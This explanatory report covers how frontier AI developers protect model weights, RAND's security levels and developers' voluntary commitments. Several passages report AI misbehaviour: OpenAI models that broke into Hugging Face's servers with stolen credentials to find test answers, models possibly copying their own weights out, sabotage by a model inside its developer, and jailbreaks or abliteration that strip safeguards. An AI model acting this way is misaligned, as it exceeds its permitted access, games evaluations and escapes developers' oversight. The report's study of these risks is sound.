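# Mandated disclosure of how frontier AI developers protect their model weights

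## What are model weights, and who might steal them?

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the model makes predictions over enormous amounts of text, and a program adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve those predictions. The finished file holds billions of weights, which represent what the model knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who has the file and enough computers to load it can run the model.

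Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic for their strongest models, keep the weights on their own machines and let the public use the models only through a service. Those weights count as unreleased even if many people use the model. California's SB 53 makes large developers of frontier models (the most advanced of their time) publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" protection.

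### Why a copied file is enough

Nearly all the expense of a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to reproduce either model would also need the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. A thief with the weights would need only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and a thousand of them make about 750 words). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These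 figures describe models that are now old, but the gap between training and running costs is wide enough that it would remain even if the figures changed considerably.

A thief also gets a model that its developer can no longer supervise. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons, it banned and reported their accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News points out that Anthropic could see this misuse partly because its models run on a closed system that it oversees. A stolen copy runs on the thief's hardware, where the developer can't monitor its use or ban accounts. The copy keeps the safeguards trained into it, but someone who can edit the weights can soon remove them. People already strip the refusals out of downloadable models, a practice known as abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity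 professor at New York University, told CBS News that with open weights the safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

Despite these risks, publishing weights is not necessarily a mistake. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need capable models too. That same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its forensic work as an attack. A developer that publishes weights can first weigh such benefits against the risks, but theft takes that choice away from the developer and from regulators. The harm from a theft depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can already download, and that lead may be modest in some areas. The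 Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some of them on particular tasks.

Nobody can reverse the theft of model weights. The developer still has its own file, so there is nothing to give back, and the thief can make more copies. The developer also can't disable a stolen copy remotely, whereas an account holder can cut off stolen access to a model by revoking the password or key. Criminals trade in these passwords and keys, which let them use a model through somebody else's account. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one such reseller, Jet Night, whose service has gone down several times, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked the keys.

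### What weight theft is not

Public discussion runs several other problems together with weight theft, and each calls for a different defence.

An intruder can change a model's weights without copying them, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour. A developer that notices can restore a clean copy, so detection matters most. After a break-in in July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached datasets and credentials, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Tampering was the right thing to check for, since anyone could already download those models and copying them would have done no harm.

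A model might also copy its own weights to a computer its developer doesn't control. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why security teams take this idea seriously. The intruder was a system of AI agents. OpenAI has said that its own models got onto the internet during a test of their hacking ability, guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers, and broke in to get them, using stolen credentials and flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The models were looking for test answers, not weights, but a model that can break into another company's servers has many of the skills it would need to carry its own weights out of its developer's.

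Distillation is the problem that gets the most attention in Washington. A company asks a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillers imitate a model using answers available to any customer, without access to its weights, so a developer could secure its weights perfectly and still suffer distillation. The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because RAND's study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft and copying.

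A laboratory's methods for training better models can be worth as much to a competitor as a finished model, and they are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that some of the insights could be passed on in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Weights are stored in one large file, which reached terabytes for the frontier models of 2024. That would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, but it is a lot to move across a monitored network unnoticed. RAND also points out that most people who work with weights never need to read the whole file, so a company can let staff use a model through an interface that resists copying. A company can't protect its training methods this way when its engineers need to know them to do their jobs.

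### Who the attackers are

An OpenAI spokesperson said in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that the company defends against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Most discussions of weight security list roughly the same attackers. RAND sorts them more finely, into five levels of capability from amateurs to the most capable states.

For now, the money for criminals seems to be in access to AI models rather than in their weights. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response arm, found in 2026 that thieves were using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at their victims' expense, in some cases at more than $100,000 a day. One supplier of keys to Jet Night, a service whose subscribers pay about $60 a month, made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly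 a million dollars. These criminals have little reason to steal weights, because they would have to find the hardware and power to run them, whereas with a stolen key the victim pays for both. The methods of entry should still worry companies that hold weights. Help Net Security lists service account keys, GitHub access tokens and active login sessions, all of which a company building models also has. Once inside, the intruders looked for more credentials, and some set up hidden accounts so that they could come back.

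Insiders are already past most of these defences. Five people familiar with OpenAI told The Indian Express that anybody at the company with access to its code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The allegation concerns conversations, so it is closer to leaked know-how than to stolen weights. Some rules, including the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, now count the model itself as an insider.

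States have the most patience and the best tools, but RAND observed in 2024 that discussions of commercial companies often left them out. States also work through the other groups, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee or buy a password from a criminal. A company that plans for each kind of attacker separately may miss combinations of them.

### What the public record shows

There is little public evidence of stolen weights. In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the strongest of its day. Its references are to a Meta language model that spread online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's own systems.

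Little had changed two and a half years later. In October 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had flagged many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but that few cases were known in which malicious actors had stolen weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters' own French translation). The story covered letters from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asking five American developers about attempts to steal their weights.

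The most relevant case since then concerns Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin it reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. In an update on 9 November it reported that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached secrets (stored keys and tokens), datasets and "incomplete model weights", as quoted by the security engineer David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*. A Bloomberg story, carried in Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), has "incomplete models" instead. A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,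 billing info during October breaches*, Fireworks told customers that a financially motivated group was behind the first breach.

Fireworks hosts open models, so the weights in question were probably customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. Partial copies of those are very different from a frontier developer's unreleased model, but the incident is still relevant to frontier developers in two ways. First, criminals who trade in stolen access reached weights too, so their business model is less reassuring than it might seem. Second, the company took about a month to go from saying "no evidence" to describing what the intruder had reached, even though it had detected the break-in and brought in professional investigators.

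A short list of known thefts could mean that few have happened, that victims haven't noticed, or that they have kept quiet. Copying a file leaves the original untouched, so the theft is easy to miss. But a download measured in terabytes is among the most conspicuous kinds of data theft, and a thief who openly used or sold the model would risk exposure. A state that wanted the weights for its own purposes would have no reason to do either. None of the cases described here is a confirmed theft of a complete, unreleased frontier model by an outside attacker, but outsiders can't tell how strongly this suggests that no such theft has happened.

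### Describing protection and achieving it

Developers began making public promises about security before any law required them to. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do to limit them. RAND describes the early ones, from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company commits to meet. Security is one such requirement, and it takes time as well as money. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. The usual reason for legislating is that the company bears the burden of delay, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who have no say in how it is protected.

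A law on protecting model weights can impose a disclosure duty, which requires developers to describe what they do without setting a standard for it, or a substantive duty, which requires them to meet a stated standard or take stated measures. For example, if a town requires restaurants to post their hygiene practices, a cook whose fridge runs at 12 degrees can comply by posting that temperature. If the town instead requires fridges to be kept at 5 degrees or below, that cook is breaking the law even if the temperature is posted.

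SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect their model weights but lets them decide how strong that protection should be. The EU goes somewhat further by requiring adequate protection, and its Code of Practice lists measures. Neither text specifies a level of security that the weights must reach. Does disclosure without such a standard make weights any harder to steal?

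## How is the security of model weights graded?

Nobody can tell whether a law has made model weights harder to steal without a way to measure how secure they are. Security engineers have become wary of fixed scales. General guides, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, leave each organisation to decide how much protection it needs. That works well enough for a company that would bear its own losses, but RAND argued that it works badly when the public shares the risk, because two companies can follow the same guide and reach very different ideas of robust security.

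RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker it should probably stop. The EU's Code of Practice and some developers' safety frameworks now cite the scale.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. The grades describe the people, time and money behind a single operation, plus what the attackers already have when they begin.

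| Grade | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
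| OC4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

The same intelligence service can appear in two rows of this table. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few targets they care about most. The budget also grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so moving up one level can take very different amounts of extra work.

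OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so a developer has to prepare for both before it can claim SL3.

### From attacks to levels

To work out what would stop each attacker, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, which it calls attack vectors. They fall into nine categories:

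- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND listed an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

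The experts then estimated the chance that a single operation of each grade would succeed with each attack against an average technology company with ordinary security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, since a real theft would usually need several attacks in a row.

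RAND's rule places each defence at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it begin at SL3. Side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against them begin at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly to add backup layers that the rule alone would not produce.

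The rule favours the defender by treating a score of 1 as out of reach. If five gangs each had a 20 per cent chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. It also warns that its scores probably understate the threat from states, since most of their operations never come to light.

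The numbers are also less exact than a table makes them look. RAND's summary puts the number of attacks that only states can manage at "about a dozen", while its main text gives eight. Counting the rows that score 1 up to OC3 and more than 1 above it gives nine. The difference matters little, but it shows roughly how much precision to expect.

### What each level adds

RAND wrote a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum it would expect of a system at that level. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 should also meet those for SL1 and SL2.

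SL1 should stop amateurs. Its measures include encrypting the weights as far as practicable, controlling and logging access to them, multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password), fairly frequent software updates and basic security training. Much of this comes with a modern cloud service. RAND considers SL1 inadequate against all but the most trivial attackers.

SL2 is meant to stop professional thieves who try many companies and steal from whichever is easiest. The developer keeps weights on servers and never on employees' own machines. It stores encryption keys in a dedicated management system, requires hardware security keys for sensitive actions, logs those actions and tracks copies of the weights across its network. Outsiders must review its security, and it runs a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. Most of these measures are good practice for any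 technology company, and the hard part is applying them everywhere. RAND's main concern at this level is an overlooked weakness that nobody has fixed.

At SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders, the developer must start assuming that the attacker already has some access. Fewer staff are authorised to work with the weights, and they do so only through a restricted software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also monitors for unusual behaviour, runs a programme against insider threats and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, including from an insider's position. Two independent layers of security should stand between an attacker and the weights.

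SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The developer isolates the storage, bans personal devices near it and uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while a processor works on it. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

Another measure at SL4 is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries at most one megabyte a second. Copying all the weights would take about 23 days, and the monitoring staff would have that long to notice. The connection could still carry roughly 200,000 tokens of ordinary text every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very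 harmful to legitimate work.

SL5 concerns the few operations that the strongest states care about most, and RAND defines it more cautiously than the other levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. Except for production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised, suppliers face strict limits, and protection matches what the American government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. The number of layers rises to eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

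### A worked example

Take an imaginary developer that encrypts its stored weights, requires multi-factor login and lets 300 employees read the weights file.

Encryption and multi-factor login are both SL1 measures. If the developer also takes the other SL1 measures, it reaches SL1, and nothing in the description puts it any higher. For SL2 it would have to do much more, including keeping the weights off laptops, managing its keys properly, tracking copies and bringing in outside reviewers. The 300 people who can read the weights make that work harder but don't rule out SL2, because RAND does not include insiders in the threat it considers at that level, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

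At SL3 those 300 people become the main obstacle. Encryption doesn't protect the weights from them, since the system decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it. Multi-factor login doesn't help either, because they are who they claim to be. An outsider who takes over one of their computers gets the same access. If each reader had a one in a thousand chance per year of stealing the file or letting a thief in, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 26 per cent with 300 readers and about 2 per cent with 20. The one in a thousand is invented, but adding readers raises the risk whatever the figure.

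Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing this conflict with a restricted interface. If the developer gave 280 of the 300 people an interface for running and adjusting the model, and left direct access to the other 20, it would remove the largest obstacle to SL3 and all 300 could keep working with the model. The developer would still need the monitoring, the insider programme, the outside attack team and the second layer.

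RAND stresses that the routes to the weights are independent, so strong protection on one does not make up for a gap on another. For example, if a researcher leaves an extra copy on a poorly protected server, a thief can take that copy instead of the well-defended original.

Both this developer and one at SL5 could truthfully say "We encrypt our model weights and require multi-factor authentication," because the levels are cumulative. The statement therefore doesn't help a reader distinguish between them. A reader would learn much more from how many people can copy the weights and by what means.

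### What a level is not

Nobody certifies that a developer has reached a security level. RAND wrote that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that deciding whether a real system meets a benchmark is difficult and sometimes controversial. Circumstances differ, and a developer may achieve the same goal with measures the benchmark doesn't list.

"SL3" therefore has two meanings. RAND defines it by outcome, meaning that the system can probably stop syndicates and insiders. People can also use it to mean that a developer has taken the measures on RAND's list. A company could take those measures carelessly and still lose its weights to a gang, or stop every gang with somewhat different measures. Checking the list is easier, but the public's interest is in the outcome, and the claim that the measures produce it rests on expert judgement.

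That judgement is firmer for the lower levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks, so RAND looked for the "center of mass" of their opinions rather than averaging their scores.

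The scale may also become outdated. RAND rates attackers by their people, time and money, and AI tools could let a small team do what once took a large one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources and that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly. If that is right, a system that stopped ten skilled criminals in 2024 might not stop ten today, even if the system had not changed.

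RAND also left open which models need which level, which depends on how dangerous the model is and whether others already offer similar abilities. The levels grade protection against the theft of weights, so they are a poor guide to how well a laboratory prevents tampering or protects its training methods. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a parallel scale for training methods, ISL1 to ISL5 (for insights), and relabelled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights). A developer might sensibly aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at once, so a claim of "Level 4" alone no longer makes clear what the company is protecting.

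### The SL5 Standard

RAND left SL5 as a list of goals, some of which depended on equipment that did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn those goals into specifications. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, published it as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, according to a talk by its co-lead (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). By the time of the draft, its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents.

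The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on NIST SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. Each control is a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. The Task Force keeps the original wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI developers. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain commands and lets the organisation choose which. The draft points developers towards operations on protected models or on the keys that protect them, and adds that one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearance grades. The web edition, which the group updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security, supply chains and physical protection.

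The draft's design centres on Weight Enclaves, which are isolated zones inside a network that itself has no outside connection. Each enclave sits within a single building. Only reviewed and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Data can leave only at a physically limited rate. Anything too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. The Task Force lists this among its open questions.

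The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. It does not ask them to operate at SL5 now. That goal requires starting years earlier on whatever takes longest, so facilities and hardware come first. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly rebuild a data centre with shielded walls and interlocking doors. Chips take even longer. The Task Force wants AI processors that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and it says current ones fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not attempt to resist physical attacks. A developer that wants better protection has to persuade the manufacturer to add it while the chip is still being designed.

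A network with no outside connection can't serve customers over the internet. The draft is therefore meant mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where the most valuable work would happen internally. The same trade-off appears in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for sites that run finished models. RAND thinks the design could be built today with proven technology, but its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make it suitable mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

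Despite its title, the document is not yet a standard that a developer could pass or fail. It covers only the measures with long lead times and describes many other controls as necessary. It also expresses doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. For the secure buildings, the draft replaces the government's accrediting official with the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, so a developer that followed it would be approving its own facilities.

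### What level have developers reached?

Published estimates are few, and none assigns a level to a named developer on the basis of an inspection.

In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully put in place. One of them, gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, is part of SL2. Five belong to SL3: fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, insider-threat programmes, several independent layers of defence, and realistic test attacks by outside experts. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, and the eighth is a security plan focused on theft. The list suggests that the industry as a whole had not reached SL3 in mid-2024, and perhaps not all of SL2.

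This estimate deserves some weight because RAND had interviewed senior people inside the companies. But it describes the field as a whole, and "not yet comprehensively" could describe a company that had barely started or one that had nearly finished. RAND also thought developers could implement most of the measures within about a year if they made them a priority, so a company that took the advice could have closed many of the gaps since.

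Judgements of the lower levels are more favourable. Many of RAND's experts understood that plenty of organisations already had many of the basic measures. In their 2026 study of training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave their impression that the measures at lower levels match industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing".

At the top of the scale, Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could defend frontier systems against the most capable states while still allowing full use of them. This is the view of one well-placed expert who was arguing for a government programme to fix the problem, but it agrees with RAND's earlier finding and the Task Force's target date, and no published evidence contradicts it. Nevo also judged that a Google DeepMind plan for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties amounted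 to SL2. That judgement was based on what the company had promised, and its actual security could be better or worse.

Together, these judgements make it very unlikely that any developer meets SL5 and likely that all of them meet SL1. A developer between those levels might be unable to stop one dishonest employee from stealing its weights, or it might be able to hold off most foreign intelligence services. No published measurement lets outsiders tell which.

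## What level of protection have developers promised voluntarily?

In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, proposed that developers publish the protocols they would use to keep the risks from those models acceptable. Anthropic piloted the first of these safety frameworks that September. By the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published a framework.

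In most frameworks, a company names a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. These safeguards usually include better protection of the weights. The value of such a promise depends on who decides whether a model has reached the threshold, which attackers the company plans to defend against, and what it will do if its security isn't ready in time.

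### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original version, the company made what it calls if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, for instance against weight theft, if a model exceeded a certain capability. It sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effects.

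In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with a description of the result they should achieve, so that it could change its methods as it learned more. The company still aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not states that specifically target the company.

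At the same time, Anthropic published its plans for reaching the standard, a list of 17 groups of security controls that is still on its website (Anthropic 2026). Employees who needed the weights would get only temporary access, after giving a reason, confirming the request with a hardware device and getting approval. Researchers would get tools that never touched the weights directly. Security staff would plant fake weight files and watch for intruders who opened them, and outside teams would stage attacks, some from an insider's position. Several of these measures appear on RAND's list for SL3. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding but said many of the controls were already in place.

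On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a capable foreign power. Version 2.2 also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and every "sophisticated insider", a term that covered anyone with continuing access to the systems that process weights, or the ability to request it. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

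The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning. For biological weapons, the company feared that many people would use a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that generally defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. Only a fairly small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the risk. For models that speed up AI research, it feared sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

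Thefts by employees are probably less common than jailbreaks, but Anthropic can't undo a theft the way it can patch a jailbreak. A small number of people can also pose a large risk together, as with the 300 readers of the weights file in the earlier example. The standard in version 2.2 would not have covered any of them.

The exclusion also affects any comparison with RAND's scale, since SL3 is meant to stop insiders too. A developer that leaves out the employees closest to the weights can take many of RAND's SL3 measures without aiming for SL3. Anthropic called the change minor and never said it couldn't meet the old wording, but outsiders can't rule that out because it made the change days before the standard took effect.

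### The rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to have specified safeguards in place before it deployed or even stored a model that had passed a threshold. The 2025 edition provided for interim steps if a model passed a threshold before those safeguards were ready. Anthropic summed up its commitment as not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards.

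Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current edition, version 3.4 of July 2026, sets the two side by side for each capability threshold:

- For models that help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that all developers take precautions against opportunistic theft.
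- For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create novel weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the industry it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
- For models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, Anthropic promises ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development. For the industry it again recommends roughly SL4, along with controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive from causing catastrophic harm.

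Anthropic therefore cites a RAND level only in the recommendations, which it says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. The recommendations also cover insider threats, which the company no longer excludes, but its own plan for them consists mainly of logging and monitoring.

Anthropic must delay a model in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It must then delay until it matches them. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological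 weapons would not trigger either duty, even if its weights were poorly protected.

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For weight security, this argument depends on how close the competitors are. If two companies have models of similar ability and one protects them at SL2, moving the other from SL3 to SL4 achieves little, since a capable thief can go to the easier target. But if one company is well ahead, a thief can't get an equivalent model from a rival, so strong protection is worth having whatever other companies do. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead reflects this, but only for models that can automate AI research.

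Critics think too little remains of Anthropic's commitments. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected to a policy based on making a strong case for safety: "They promise make a good argument. They decide what is a good argument." Nathan Calvin charged that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of decisions the company had made to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. The list shows that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of its own interests, but Calvin's charge was about what the company is obliged to do, and the policy's text supports him.

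### Goals with dates

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published its more specific security plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the goals in the roadmap ambitious but achievable, and says in the policy that they are public goals it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments.

As of May 2026, the Roadmap had two security goals. The first was a pair of "moonshot" research projects, one on a mock secure research environment and the other on provable inference, which would let a developer prove what its computers had run. The second was a general hardening of Anthropic's internal systems by July 2027. Anthropic has a list of improvements for this and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them. It moved the target for the first phase of the moonshot projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that it could put people on the hardening work. Anthropic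 left some details out of the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams, or dramatically accelerate it, as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 for the industry once models can do this, but the hardening is due some months later than that. The company has also become sceptical that isolated networks, on which SL5 depends, are feasible within one to two years. It adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", so in the Roadmap it promises effort but not a particular level of protection.

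In November 2026, Anthropic went further than it had promised. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it would hold back its next model. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make weights harder to steal, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a release. Amodei also mentioned release delays, which he attributed to classifiers meant to catch misuse.

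Anthropic's voluntary pause gives some reason to trust the company. It is a less useful guide to what anyone can rely on next time, because Anthropic set the higher standard itself and will decide when it has met it. Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders don't know how serious those issues were, so they can't tell whether the number reflects weak security or thorough checking.

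### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind has recommended a security level for each of its "critical capability levels" since it revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current edition, version 3.1 from 17 April 2026, follows RAND's security levels, except for a "Security Level 2+" that the company added (Google DeepMind, 2026).

| When a model can... | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
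|---|---|---|
| Help low- to medium-resourced actors cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Those who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal it at the level of an OC3 group |
| Help enough with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want it, but defenders can adapt, so the cost of higher security is probably not justified |
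| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could advance faster, though much of the gain comes from the surrounding systems |
| Automate any Google team working on AI capabilities at comparable cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power might quickly reach far stronger models |

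Level 2+ builds on RAND's SL2 with measures such as insider-risk teams, background checks, simulated attacks and round-the-clock incident response to counter insiders and well-resourced criminals. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats the introduction of Level 2+ in April as raising the standard for misuse risks. Before this change, Nevo judged that Google DeepMind's plan for mass-casualty models amounted to SL2.

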